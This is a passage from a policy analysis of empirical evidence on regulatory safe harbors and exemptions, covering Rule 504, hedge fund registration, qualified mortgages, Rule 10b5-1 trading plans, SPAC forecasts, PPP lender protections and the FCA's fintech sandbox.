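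Kahlon argued in his defense that large brokerage firms had vetted the trades, and that one had investigated the Texas exemption and kept doing business with him for months. The judge gave this no weight, but it suggests that private gatekeepers did not stop the practice even when they looked at it directly.

These cases show that some of the abuse moved to the exception that remained after the 1999 repair, but we can't tell whether the repair reduced fraud overall, because nobody counted it before or after. The cases also show the limits of Breeden's preference for punishing fraudsters over restricting sales. A judge ordered Bronson to repay up to $12 million and pay an $875,000 penalty, but Westfair Online reports that Bronson had filed for bankruptcy, claiming assets of $17,250.

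### Higher ceilings since 2016

The SEC (2016) raised the Rule 504 ceiling from $1 million to $5 million and repealed Rule 505. It also added the bad-actor disqualification, a stronger measure it had held in reserve in 1999. The 2016 decision gave states more room to review offerings jointly across a region. In 2020 the SEC raised the ceiling again, to $10 million, according to Frantz Ward's *SEC Amends Rules to Simplify Exempt Offerings and Increase Dollar Limits* (2020).

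Rule 504 is still little used, even though its ceiling has risen tenfold. Companies raised $246 million under the rule in the year to June 2024, according to Crowdfund Insider's *SEC Small Business Advocate Publishes Small Business Capital Formation Report*. The following year's $300 million was still less than 0.1% of the Rule 506(b) total. When the SEC removed the conditions on advertising and resale in 1992, promoters rushed to use the exemption. When it raised the ceiling in 2016 and 2020 but left those conditions alone, little changed. The contrast suggests the conditions mattered more than the size limit, although by 2016 most companies had long since settled on Rule 506. These figures don't measure fraud.

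### Hedge funds: in, out and in again

Hedge funds are private investment funds for wealthy people and institutions. Managers often have a lot of freedom in valuing their funds' assets, because many of the assets have no market price. For years an adviser with fewer than 15 clients did not have to register with the SEC, and a feeder fund with many investors counted as one client. About half of hedge funds had registered anyway, some because their clients wanted it.

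The SEC closed this exemption in December 2004. Phillip Goldstein, a fund manager, sued, and in June 2006 a federal appeals court unexpectedly struck down the rule. The SEC let the newly registered funds withdraw their registrations. Congress then restored the registration requirement in the Dodd-Frank Act, and the SEC adopted the new rules in June 2011.

Honigsberg (2019), in *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance*, used these reversals to test whether registration makes funds report their results more honestly. The study looked for suspicious patterns in the monthly returns that funds send to a commercial database to attract investors. Counting fraud cases would not have worked, because the SEC brought only six enforcement actions against hedge funds in 2003 and inspections of the newly registered funds would have skewed the count.

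One sign of misreported returns is a shortage of small losses. Investors like funds that rarely lose money, so a manager who is down 0.2% has a reason to value the assets slightly higher and report a small gain. Honigsberg counted each fund's months in three bands: losses of 0.5% to 1%, losses of up to 0.5%, and gains of up to 0.5%. Honestly reported returns should spread fairly smoothly across the three. A fund that had four months in each outer band and none in the middle one over a 30-month period would count as suspicious. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, reported losses in only 16 of 215 months.

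The other sign is unusually high returns in December, after allowing for market conditions. A manager who has held back some gains has reason to report them then, because the annual bonus depends on the year's result and the auditors usually arrive at the end of the year.

Honigsberg used difference-in-differences, comparing funds that had to register with funds that had already registered and whose status did not change. She measured both groups for 30 months before and 30 months after each change in the law. The table gives the share of funds that showed each sign.

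| Rule change and sign | Newly registered funds, before → after | Comparison funds, before → after | Difference in the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, too few small losses | 13% → 6% | 7% → 12% | −12 points |
| 2004, high December returns | 13% → 11% | 8% → 19% | −13 points |
| 2011, too few small losses | 3% → 1% | 1% → 2% | −3 points |
| 2011, high December returns | 37% → 12% | 31% → 33% | −27 points |

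In the 2004 result, the share of newly registered funds with too few small losses halved, but only from about 16 funds to 8. Much of the estimated effect comes from the comparison funds, which looked worse after 2004. If they got worse for a reason that didn't affect the registered funds, the estimate would show an improvement that never happened. Honigsberg found that foreign funds with no connection to American regulation followed the same trend as the comparison funds. This supports the view that market conditions had made suspicious patterns more common everywhere, and that registration limited them among the newly registered funds.

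The 2011 result is cleaner because the comparison funds hardly changed, while December spikes among the newly registered funds fell by two-thirds. But nearly all of the effect comes from those spikes, which about a third of long-registered funds also showed. Either those funds were holding back gains to report in December, or the test also flags honest managers who had good Decembers. Such false positives do not bias the comparison as long as they are equally common in both groups.

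Honigsberg could not fully check whether the groups had moved in parallel before each change, because each measurement takes 30 months of data and many funds do not last long enough to provide an earlier one. A version with longer periods gave weaker but broadly similar results. Still, coincidence is a less likely explanation because the results favored registration twice, seven years apart and in different markets.

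### Funds that only had to disclose

Registration requires an adviser to publish a form about its business, follow compliance rules (such as appointing a chief compliance officer), and accept inspections. Because these requirements begin together, a fall in misreporting after registration could come from any of them.

Under the 2011 rules, advisers with less than $150 million in private funds, or with only venture capital funds, became "exempt reporting advisers". They had to file all or part of the public form, but the SEC exempted them from the compliance rules and routine inspections. They are the most informative group in the study because disclosure was the only new duty they faced.

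Advisers must state on the form, under penalty of perjury, among other things, whether an independent accountant audits them, who the auditor is, what conflicts of interest they have and whether they have broken the law before. The form does not regulate their conduct, so an adviser with no auditor may continue without one but must say so.

Suspicious signs fell from 46 to 12 per 100 funds among the disclosure-only funds, and from 39 to 13 among the fully regulated funds. Honigsberg also compared advisers just below and just above the $150 million line, who should be similar, and found no significant difference in how far their signs fell. She concludes that disclosure requirements alone can reduce misreporting.

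The evidence that disclosure helped is good, but the evidence that inspections and compliance rules added nothing is much weaker. The comparison around the line covers only 49 funds, and its margin of error is plus or minus about 38 signs per 100 funds. That is more than the whole estimated effect of registration in 2011, so the comparison could have missed a substantial effect of inspections.

Auditors seem to explain part of the improvement. Among newly registered funds that already had an auditor, 18% switched to another after the 2004 rule and 17% after the 2011 rule, nearly always to one of the four largest firms. None of the comparison funds switched. Funds that switched or hired an auditor generally improved the most, though a manager who has decided to be more honest may also be more willing to hire a good auditor. After 2011, funds that disclosed past violations or serious conflicts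 of interest also improved more than others, as one would expect if managers worried about who would read the form.

Many exemptions assume that wealthy and expert buyers can look after themselves. Hedge fund investors are among the most expert investors, and many could already get most of the information on request, but reporting still improved when advisers had to publish it.

### Why the 2006 reversal proves less

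Honigsberg found that after the 2006 court decision removed the registration requirement, signs of misreporting rose among the funds that withdrew, relative to the comparison funds. This is consistent with registration reducing misreporting, but she treats the result as descriptive because the funds chose whether to leave.

Of the 157 newly registered funds in the sample, 55 withdrew and 102 stayed. Managers who planned to misreport their results had more reason to withdraw, but so did managers of failing funds that needed to save money. Only 10 of the 55 funds that withdrew were still in the data for the 2011 test, compared with 47 of the 102 that stayed. The funds that withdrew may therefore have been heading for trouble regardless of the rule.

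The rise was also only relative to the comparison funds. Signs fell from 11 per 100 to 9 among the withdrawing funds and from 22 to 6 among the comparison funds. When Honigsberg matched each withdrawing fund to a similar one that had long been registered, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The results from 2004 and 2011 are stronger evidence because the law decided which funds had to register.

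### A temporary category for mortgages

The Dodd-Frank Act also requires mortgage lenders to check that borrowers can afford their loans, and lets borrowers sue lenders that do not. A lender can reduce the risk of losing such a suit by making a "qualified mortgage". If the loan has an ordinary price, the lender gets a safe harbor, which means a court must accept that it made the check. If the loan is expensive, the borrower can still try to prove that the lender did not.

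The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which wrote the details in 2013, set a strict main definition: the borrower's total monthly debt payments could not exceed 43% of income, which lenders had to calculate according to a detailed appendix. The Bureau worried that this would sharply reduce lending in a market still recovering from the 2008 crash, so it added a temporary category for loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy. These two companies, which the government had taken over in 2008, buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them to investors. Loans in this category qualified without the 43% limit, as long as they avoided features such as interest-only payments and high fees.

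The category took effect in January 2014 with the main rule. It was to expire on January 10, 2021, or earlier if the companies left government control. The Bureau expected lenders to use the seven years to shift toward loans that met the main definition and loans outside it.

Lenders did not shift away from the temporary category. In 2018 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought or guaranteed about 957,000 loans to borrowers whose debt payments exceeded 43% of income, or 16% of all new first mortgages on homes that year. The Bureau's five-year review, published in 2019, found that the category had kept a large share of the market. Lenders found the appendix hard to apply to people with irregular income, such as the self-employed. The temporary category, by contrast, let them use the two companies' automated systems and gave them a ready buyer for the loan. While it lasted, few lenders had a reason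 to build an alternative. Some sandbox firms have likewise kept special terms after their tests ended.

In July 2019 the Bureau said it would let the category expire on time or after a short extension. In October 2020 it extended the category until a new main definition was ready. That definition, adopted in December 2020, replaced the 43% limit with a requirement that the loan's interest rate and fees be close to those of a typical low-risk loan. Most loans that had relied on the temporary category could now qualify permanently. In 2021 the Bureau gave lenders until October 2022 to switch to the new definition. By then, however, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had already agreed with the Treasury to stop buying loans that met only the old test if the borrower applied in July 2021 or later.

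The expiry date forced a decision by giving the Bureau more reason to collect evidence on the 43% limit and to replace it. But it did not work as a way to end the relief, because by 2019 letting the relief lapse without a replacement would have put hundreds of thousands of loans a year outside the safe harbor. A sunset clause is most credible while few firms rely on the privilege, and this one gave firms seven years to become dependent on it.

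The evidence on loan performance supports the new definition better than it tests the old category. The Bureau examined loans from before the 2008 crash and more recent ones, and found that borrowers with higher debt payments relative to income were more likely to fall behind within two years. A loan's price predicted this better, which makes sense because lenders set the price after looking at credit history and down payment as well as debt.

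These figures do not show whether the temporary category let in bad loans. Borrowers with high debts who passed the two companies' screening usually had other strengths, such as savings or a good credit record. Most of them repaid during years of rising house prices and falling unemployment, when few borrowers of any kind defaulted. Lenders had also abandoned the riskiest products before 2014. The category started on the same day as the duty it softened, and the definition that replaced it kept most of its loans eligible, so the lenders who relied on it never faced the duty without relief.

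## Transaction data on safe harbors from liability

The qualified mortgage protects lenders from borrowers' lawsuits. Other American safe harbors protect executives who sell their own company's shares, companies that publish forecasts, and lenders that made pandemic loans. These safe harbors are legally closer to the relief proposed in the RISE Act and in the bills on certifying AI models than Regulation D is, because they limit who is liable for harm. They also leave better records. For example, an executive's sale has a date and a price, so a researcher can check how the share price moved afterward without waiting for a lawsuit.

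### How a trading plan becomes cover

Companies pay executives largely in shares, and executives nearly always know something the public does not. An honest executive who sells shares to buy a house therefore risks being accused of insider trading if the price later falls. In August 2000, according to King & Spalding, the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1, which gives an affirmative defense to executives who trade under a written plan made in advance.

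Until 2023 the rule set no minimum wait between adopting a plan and selling under it. Suppose a chief executive learns on March 1 that the company's biggest customer is leaving. On March 2 she signs a plan telling her broker to sell 100,000 shares three days later, and the broker sells them at $50. On April 20 the company announces the loss of the customer, and the price falls to $35. She has avoided a loss of $1.5 million, and she can present the signed plan as evidence that she arranged the sale in advance.

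The plan gave her no legal protection, because she already knew the news when she signed it. But to show this, an accuser would have to find out when she signed and what she knew that day. The public form that reports an executive's sale did not have to mention a plan. The signing date appeared only on Form 144, a notice that covers sales of restricted stock. *Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) reports that 99% of these notices from 2016 to 2019 were filed on paper and that the SEC destroyed them after 90 days. The SEC would have destroyed hers about six weeks after the bad news came out.

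Having a plan also helped executives in court. Investors who sue for securities fraud must allege facts that suggest an intent to deceive before they can demand internal documents. Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025), in *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, report that judges usually did not see sales under a plan as a sign of that intent, even when the sales came soon after its adoption. A plan could therefore help end a case before anyone had to say when the executive learned the news. In cases decided in 2015 and 2022, judges were less trusting because the sales came quickly or were unusually large.

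The example resembles the case of Terren Peizer, chief executive of the health company Ontrak, who knew about the loss of a major customer when he began selling shares three days after adopting a plan. Prosecutors announced the charges in March 2023, more than 22 years after the SEC adopted the rule. The case was the first criminal prosecution for insider trading under a plan.

An executive could also profit from a plan adopted without any inside information. Suppose the head of a drug company schedules a sale at $50 for the day before the company publishes trial results, which are equally likely to send the price to $70 or $30. If he learns that the drug works, he cancels the sale and sells later at $70, and if he learns that it failed, he lets the sale go ahead at $50. He receives $60 a share on average, while an investor without the information can expect only $50. SEC guidance allowed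 this because the law forbids trading on inside information, and cancelling a sale is not a trade.

### Three warning signs

Larcker and colleagues bought scans of the paper notices from a company that sends couriers to the SEC's reading room. The scans covered 20,595 plans, under which 10,123 executives sold $105.3 billion of shares between January 2016 and May 2020. They compared each stock's performance with that of others in its industry over the six months after the first sale. If the stock did worse, the executive had avoided a loss by selling.

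| Feature of the plan | Share of plans | Average performance against the industry |
|---|---|---|
| First sale within 30 days of adoption | 14% | −2.5% |
| First sale 30 to 60 days after adoption | 25% | −1.5% |
| Only one sale | 49% | −4% when the wait was short; negative at every length of wait |
| First sale before the next earnings announcement | 38% | −2% to −3% |

These losses overlap because a single plan can have all the warning signs, such as one that schedules a single sale two weeks after it is adopted, just before an earnings announcement. The median sale with a wait of under 30 days was $573,000, so a 2.5% loss would be only about $14,000. But a 2.5% average could also mean that one executive in ten escaped a 25% fall and the other nine gained nothing. Larcker and colleagues acknowledge that good timing does not prove that any particular executive used inside information.

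The best evidence of abuse is that the advantage faded with time. When executives waited more than 60 days to make their first sale, their shares on average no longer underperformed the industry. A longer wait should have made less difference if executives were simply good at recognizing overpriced shares. But executives with single-sale plans avoided losses however long they waited, which suggests that a waiting period alone would not fix those plans.

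The law firm Davis Polk objects in *SEC adopts major changes insider transactions* that SEC enforcement had never found a wide pattern of abuse. The lack of such findings is weak evidence of good behavior, because the agency was throwing away the forms that recorded when executives adopted their plans.

The evidence is mixed on whether executives who sell under a plan trade more opportunistically than those who sell without one. *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (Jagolinzer, 2009) found that plan users earned larger abnormal returns, meaning gains beyond what the market would explain, than colleagues who did not use plans. Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023) found signs of opportunism in sales under plans, but less than in sales outside them. If the later result is right, the safe harbor attracted mostly honest users but still gave cover to some dishonest ones.

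### The 2022 repair

In December 2022 the SEC tightened the conditions by adding the 90-day wait and the good-faith certificate. The wait also applies when an executive changes a plan, and it lasts until at least two business days after the company reports its results for that quarter. According to Hunton's *SEC Unanimously Approves New 10b5-1 Plan Conditions and Expands Required Disclosures*, the wait cannot exceed 120 days, and the most common voluntary wait had been 30 days. The chief executive who signed her plan on March 2 would have to wait until May 31 to sell, almost six weeks after the public learned about the lost customer.

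The certificate must also state that the executive has no important nonpublic information. Executives can no longer run overlapping plans, which had let them cancel the ones that turned out badly, and they may use only one single-sale plan in any 12 months. Larcker and colleagues had recommended banning single-sale plans altogether.

Executives must now also tick a box on the public form if a sale took place under a plan, and give the date they adopted the plan. Each quarter, companies must disclose which directors and officers adopted or ended plans, along with the plans' main terms other than price (A&O Shearman's *SEC changes requirements for Rule 10b5-1 plans*).

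The effect of a waiting period may depend on whether executives disclose their trading plans. In the theoretical model in Yang's *Disclosing and cooling-off*, a longer wait helps small investors if plans are secret, because the executive's information goes stale. If executives must announce their plans in advance, a longer wait can hurt small investors, because the executive's information takes longer to reach the price and other informed traders have more time to profit. The SEC's rule falls between these cases, since the adoption of a plan usually becomes public before the first sale but the price terms do not. The model therefore doesn't clearly show whether the 90-day wait helps or hurts small investors.

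### Did executives gain less?

Kim and colleagues studied 174,634 sales by officers and directors from 2021 to 2024, about half of them under trading plans. The share of plan sales made within 90 days of the plan's adoption fell from 31.1% to 1.7%. Many executives instead sold between 90 and 120 days after adoption, close to the earliest date allowed, much as companies cluster just below a size threshold.

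The timing of sales changed as the SEC intended, but executives' advantage is harder to measure. Before the reform, shares tended to fall after executives sold them under plans. After it, returns following a plan sale were 1.9 percentage points higher over 30 days and 6.3 points higher over 180 days. A higher return after the sale means the seller avoided less of a loss. On the median plan sale of about $335,000, the 180-day difference is worth about $21,000. Executives also became 3.4 percentage points less likely to sell under a plan before their company missed its earnings forecast.

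Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten (2025), in *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, linked 158,000 sales to the dates when executives adopted their plans and reached a different conclusion. Before the reform, executives earned substantial abnormal returns on single-sale plans and on sales soon after adoption. The reform ended these trades, but executives' abnormal returns did not decline. Divakaruni and colleagues suggest that many executives or companies were already restraining themselves, and that some opportunistic selling shifted to trades that the new rule only just allows.

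Only about 90,000 of the sales Kim and colleagues studied took place under plans, and before the reform only about half of these came with an adoption date, because disclosing it was voluntary. Divakaruni and colleagues have a date for all 158,000 of their sales, so they must have used more years, other records or a different way of counting. While disclosure was voluntary, executives who sold suspiciously soon after adopting a plan had the least reason to give the date. Larcker and colleagues used forms on which the date was mandatory and found that 58% of sales took place within 90 days of adoption, almost twice the rate in Kim and colleagues' earlier period.

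The choice of years also affects the results. Kim and colleagues' earlier period includes the fall in share prices from January to October 2022, while the market mostly rose in their later one. They subtract the market's return from each share's, but this may not remove the whole difference between the periods. When they dropped the 2022 sales, the improvement in returns remained, but the fall in sales before missed earnings was no longer statistically significant. When they extended the earlier period back to 2006, the effects were weaker but in the same direction.

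The 6.3-point gain is also too large to be easily explained by limits on quick sales and single-sale plans, so something else probably contributed. Larcker and colleagues' averages imply that quick sales lowered the six-month return on a typical plan by about 0.7 points (14% of plans × 2.5, plus 25% × 1.5). Even if every single-sale plan had avoided the worst average loss of 4%, the figure would be only about 2 points.

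Kim and colleagues partly address this with a difference-in-differences design that uses executives' sales outside plans as the comparison group. Plan sales improved more, which is evidence that the rule had a real effect. But executives choose whether to sell through a plan. Suppose 20 of 100 plan sales are abusive, and the executives who made 10 of them stop using plans. The abusive share falls from 20% to 11% even though none of the remaining sellers has changed their behavior.

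To test for such switching, Kim and colleagues followed "potential abusers", executives who had at least once sold within 90 days of adopting a plan. Their plan sales dropped sharply while their other sales stayed level, so most seem to have sold less instead of moving those sales outside the plans. Their sales outside plans still tended to come before price falls. The label is broad, since executives with this record made 69% of the sales the researchers classified, and many of them had surely done nothing wrong.

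Prices may also fall less after executives disclose plan sales because investors now trust the label more, even if executives know as much as before. Kim and colleagues therefore looked at how much prices moved on the day of the sale, before the public knew who was selling. These movements also shrank for plan sales, as expected if the sellers had less private information.

### The rule or the compliance department

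Honigsberg and Jackson (*Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, 2026) accept that behavior improved but question why it did. Most public companies have insider trading policies, which often ban trading in the weeks before earnings announcements and require a lawyer's approval for each plan. These policies were changing while the SEC was writing its rule. In 2021 the agency sued Matthew Panuwat, a drug company employee who had bought shares in a competitor, and relied partly on the wording of his employer's policy. Law firms told clients to review their policies, and in November 2022 one advised clients to adopt waiting periods before the SEC required them.

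Kim and colleagues found that the improvement was concentrated in companies where fast selling had been common. They interpret this as evidence that the rule worked best where controls were weak. Honigsberg and Jackson reply that these companies also had the most room to tighten their own controls. Both explanations fit the finding, and the rule may have worked partly by prompting companies to tighten their controls. The law firms' memos show what lawyers advised, but Honigsberg and Jackson do not measure how many companies followed the advice. Companies must now file their insider trading policies with their annual reports, which will help researchers study later changes but not this one.

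The Peizer prosecution is another possible cause. Prosecutors announced it two days after the waiting period took effect, so any fear it caused is hard to separate from the effect of the rule. According to CRA's *Insider Trading Market Manipulation Literature Watch 2025Q3* (2025), Brochet and colleagues found that share prices rose on news that the reform was coming, especially at companies whose executives had sold often or profitably under plans. The reaction to the SEC's first enforcement action over a plan was particularly strong. Investors seem to have valued enforcement as well as the new conditions.

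The strongest evidence that the conditions themselves changed behavior is that fast sales nearly disappeared. A general rise in caution would not produce such an abrupt change at exactly 90 days. The evidence that executives as a group now profit less from what they know is weaker, and Divakaruni and colleagues' result is a good reason not to treat that question as settled.

### Who left, and what it cost

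Plan sales fell only from 52.5% to 50.3% of all executive sales, although the American Bar Association had warned that a long wait would drive honest executives away from plans. Kim and colleagues think the actual fall was somewhat larger, because some executives did not report their plans before the box became mandatory.

*Do Stricter Insider Selling Policies Impede Market Efficiency and Hurt Innocent Players?* (Ye, Zeng and Zhang, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) examines which companies left. Their earlier plan sales had tended to come before price falls, a pattern that would not be expected if honest companies had left because of the paperwork. More companies joined after the reform than before, and the newcomers showed no such pattern. The stricter conditions therefore seem to have discouraged mainly the users with the most to gain from abuse, though a company's past sales are only indirect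 evidence of why it left.

The two teams disagree about whether the market became less efficient, though any loss appears small. In theory, informed selling helps prices absorb bad news sooner. Kim and colleagues found that prices became slightly less efficient at companies where fast selling had been common, measured by whether price swings over a few seconds matched those over longer periods. Ye and colleagues compared companies that used plans with companies that did not and found no significant loss on five other measures. They also found that outside investors looked up the affected companies' filings more often, which may have replaced some of the lost information.

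### Cancellation and delayed disclosure

Executives can still cancel a plan after learning good news. The company must disclose the cancellation, but only in its next quarterly or annual report. Kim and colleagues found 311 cancellations between June 2023 and June 2025, and the public learned of them 82 days later on average. Share prices tended to rise after executives canceled, which is consistent with some of them canceling because they knew good news was coming. Nobody had to report cancellations before 2023, so there is no earlier rate for comparison.

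An executive who gives shares to charity can deduct what they were worth on the day of the gift. Until the SEC began requiring a report within two business days, executives could often wait until the next year to report a gift, which let them backdate it to a day when the share price was high. After the change, the average reporting delay fell from 55 days to five. Share prices had typically peaked around the date of gifts above $1 million, and this pattern disappeared. Smaller gifts showed no such improvement, but backdating them had offered less tax benefit.

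Prompt reporting seems to have stopped one abuse, but another remained possible where reports were late. Faster reporting may also have had a drawback. *Insider Reporting of Gifts* (2026) found that companies whose executives had often made gifts on days when the stock price was unusually high cut their research and development spending after the reform.

### Forecasts in shell-company mergers

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects public companies from investors' lawsuits over forecasts. A company is protected if it labels a statement as a forecast and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. The SEC can still sue. Congress wanted companies to share their plans without facing a lawsuit each time they missed a target.

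The act does not cover initial public offerings, when investors have the least history to judge a company by. Some companies instead went public by merging with special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), which had already sold shares to the public. Many lawyers concluded that the act protected forecasts in the merger documents. The act also excluded "blank check" companies, but the definition covered only those that issued penny stock, and most SPACs raised too much money to fall under it.

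The people who set up a SPAC usually received about a fifth of its shares for almost nothing. Those shares became worthless if the SPAC did not complete a merger in time, typically two years, so its founders gained from nearly any merger that shareholders would accept. Forecasting steep revenue growth made shareholders more likely to accept one.

*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) found that about 80% of companies that merged with SPACs published projections. Only about 35% met or beat their revenue projections, and the results were worse for years further ahead. *Should SPAC Forecasts Be Sacked?* (Dambra, Even-Tov and George, 2023) found that companies with more ambitious growth forecasts attracted more trading by small investors, and that their shares later did worse.

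Missing a forecast is not fraud, and many of these companies were young and had little revenue on which to base one. But unbiased forecasts should be too low about as often as too high, so roughly half of the companies should have met theirs. Shared bad luck, such as supply shortages in 2021, could explain part of the shortfall. Researchers also lack a good comparison group, because companies that go public in the ordinary way rarely publish forecasts. The data are good evidence of optimism but cannot show how much of it the legal protection caused, because the rewards for completing a merger also encouraged optimism.

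In January 2024 the SEC removed the protection by redefining "blank check company" to include SPACs. It also required merger documents to explain the assumptions behind projections, and made the private company legally responsible for the registration document alongside the SPAC. By then the boom had ended, with the number of SPACs selling shares to the public falling from more than 600 in 2021 to about 30 in 2023. A simple comparison of forecasts before and after the new rule would therefore involve very different companies.

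### Pandemic lenders and the borrower's word

The Paycheck Protection Program lent $793 billion to American businesses in 2020 and 2021. A business could usually borrow about two and a half months of payroll, and the government forgave the loan if the business spent it mainly on wages. Private lenders handled the applications. To get the money out quickly, Congress let them rely on borrowers' own certifications and protected them from penalties if the borrowers had lied.

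A lender normally checks borrowers because it loses money when they default. Here the government guaranteed the whole loan, so the lender lost nothing if a borrower lied or defaulted, and it earned a fee on every loan. In 2020 the fee on a $20,000 loan was 5%, or $1,000. For 2021 Congress raised it to $2,500 to encourage lenders to serve the smallest businesses. An online lender with automated processing could earn much more by making many loans, and careful checks would only have slowed it down.

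In *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023) searched PPP loan records for signs of misreporting. These signs were businesses missing from state registers, several businesses at one home address, implausibly high pay per employee, and large gaps between the number of jobs a business claimed in PPP and in another relief program. In an earlier version of the study, out of 11.8 million loans, about 1.8 million, worth $76 billion, had at least one of these signs.

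The suspicious loans were concentrated among certain fintech lenders, firms that lend mainly online, often through a partner bank. The share of fintech loans that were suspicious was four times as high in 2021 as at the start of the program, and fintechs' share of the lending had grown. The government forgave suspicious loans about as often as others.

The main reply is that honest small businesses also show these signs. A self-employed hairdresser, for example, may work from home and have no reason to register a company. Fintechs served more of these borrowers. *Can FinTech Reduce Disparities in Access to Finance?* (Erel and Liebersohn, 2022) found that fintech loans were more common in areas with fewer bank branches, lower incomes and larger minority populations. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that automated lending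 increased loans to Black-owned businesses. A bank that lent only to existing customers would have made fewer suspicious loans but left many of these businesses without help.

This reply explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Griffin and colleagues found that the four signs tended to agree with seven further measures of misreporting. Suspicious loans were also far more common at some fintechs than at others, and a difference between online and bank customers does not easily explain that variation.

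Official estimates of the fraud vary widely too. In 2023 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which ran the program, put potentially fraudulent loans at $64 billion. The agency itself estimated likely fraud at $36 billion across all its pandemic programs, arguing that many loans with warning signs proved legitimate on closer review.

Every lender had the same legal protection, so the protection alone cannot explain why some made so many more suspicious loans. Banks that lent mostly to existing customers had already checked who they were and wanted to keep their business, unlike lenders that dealt with strangers for a one-time fee. The protection probably did the most damage where a lender had no other reason to check borrowers. Nobody can test this directly, because the program had no unprotected lenders for comparison.

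The protection shielded lenders from liability for borrowers' lies but not for the lenders' own misconduct. In 2024 the online lender Kabbage, by then bankrupt, agreed to pay up to $120 million to settle government claims that it had inflated loan amounts and neglected fraud checks. How much the government would recover depended on the assets left in the bankruptcy.

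## Evaluations of financial sandboxes

Most research on sandboxes measures whether the chosen firms raised money, and very little measures what happened to their customers. Sandboxes should produce better records than the protections for pandemic lenders did, because a regulator picks each firm individually and monitors it during testing, whereas Congress protected every pandemic lender on the same terms and left the checking for later.

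### How the British sandbox admits and releases firms

The FCA opened the first financial sandbox to applications in May 2016. *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes* (Nabil, 2024) lists the eligible applicants as firms that the FCA already authorises, firms seeking authorisation, and technology companies that want to offer something new in the British financial market. Firms that are not ready to test can get advice through a separate program, the Innovation Pathway. In the early years the FCA admitted firms in cohorts, and the first five, from 2016 to 2019, included 111 companies.

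If a startup with a savings app meets the FCA's entry conditions, it might receive a restricted authorisation to serve 500 customers for six months, with agreed safeguards such as a promise to repay any losses. To continue after the test, the startup must get the restriction lifted by meeting the ordinary rules. Otherwise it has to close the app and return its customers' money.

The FCA published an assessment of its own program in 2017, about a year after the first tests. *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a 2025 article by Allen, a law professor at American University, summarizes the results. The FCA credited the sandbox with getting products to market faster and perhaps more cheaply, helping firms raise money, letting them test more products, and building in safeguards for consumers. Only the last directly concerns customers, and part of the FCA's evidence for it was that staff had worked with firms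 to design safeguards for each test, which doesn't show whether the safeguards worked.

### Did the firms raise more money?

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) published the first statistical evaluation, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*. They collected data on the capital that British financial technology ("fintech") firms raised from 2014 to 2019. Because firms entered the sandbox at different times, the researchers could compare a firm that entered in 2016 with one that would not enter until 2018, as well as with similar firms that never entered. Later entrants also applied and were accepted by the FCA, so comparing earlier entrants with them involves less selection bias than comparing sandbox firms with all other firms.

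After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by 50% (for example, from 10% to 15%). They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents. If the 15% covers all firms, including those that raised nothing, the average funding round must have been about 23% smaller after entry (1.15 / 1.5 ≈ 0.77). That would make sense if the sandbox mostly helped small firms raise small sums.

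The working paper version, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), reports a larger effect for small and young firms and a smaller one for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law. After entering the sandbox, firms attracted more first-time investors and a larger share of investors from abroad. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that the sandbox reduced both investors' lack of information about the firms and the firms' difficulty in dealing with regulation.

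These results do not rule out that admission served as a "stamp of approval". An investor in Singapore can't easily check a young London startup, but can see that the FCA admitted it. A stamp of approval would explain the results for small firms, new investors and foreign investors just as well. The result for chief executives is the best evidence that the FCA's guidance mattered, because someone who already knows the rules gains less from a case officer's help. But investors may also need less reassurance about a startup run by a financial lawyer.

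If guidance explains the gains, a regulator could help many more firms and expect similar results. If the regulator's stamp of approval explains them, the gains depend on turning other firms away, and some of the money may have come at the expense of those firms.

Regulatory approval may also mislead customers. In 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American agency that wrote the qualified mortgage rules, gave legal protection to certain products of Payactiv, a company that lets workers draw their wages before payday. Payactiv then described itself as "CFPB-approved". In 2022 the Bureau told the company that it was considering ending the protection because such statements wrongly suggested an endorsement. According to American Banker's *CFPB terminates Payactiv’s sandbox approval order*, Payactiv replied that it had already changed the wording in early 2021 to say that it had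 an "approval order from CFPB", a difference few workers would have noticed. The same problem arises outside sandboxes. Investors in London Capital & Finance, a British firm that collapsed in 2019, had been reassured by its FCA authorisation.

Cornelli and colleagues note that sandboxes often cost public money, and that helping young firms raise capital is only one aim alongside consumer welfare and financial stability. Their results therefore do not show that sandboxes make society better off.

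### Were the firms already stronger?

In the staggered comparison, a rise in funding after entry could partly reflect timing. The FCA admits firms when they are ready to test, which is about when a startup would look for investors anyway.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, examined separately whether sandbox firms did better than similar firms outside the sandbox and whether they did better after entry than before. They matched each sandbox firm to a randomly chosen high-growth startup from the same industry and founding year. This left 38 pairs for the funding data and 46 for the company accounts.

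Sandbox firms were already stronger than the matched startups, with an average of 22 employees against 11, and they raised capital in 17.4% of quarters against 12.8%. But they did not raise capital more often after entering the sandbox. They raised it in 19.6% of quarters before entry and 16.2% after, a difference small enough to be chance. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox works more by screening firms than by speeding them up. They found similar results when they instead compared firms already in the sandbox with firms still waiting to enter.

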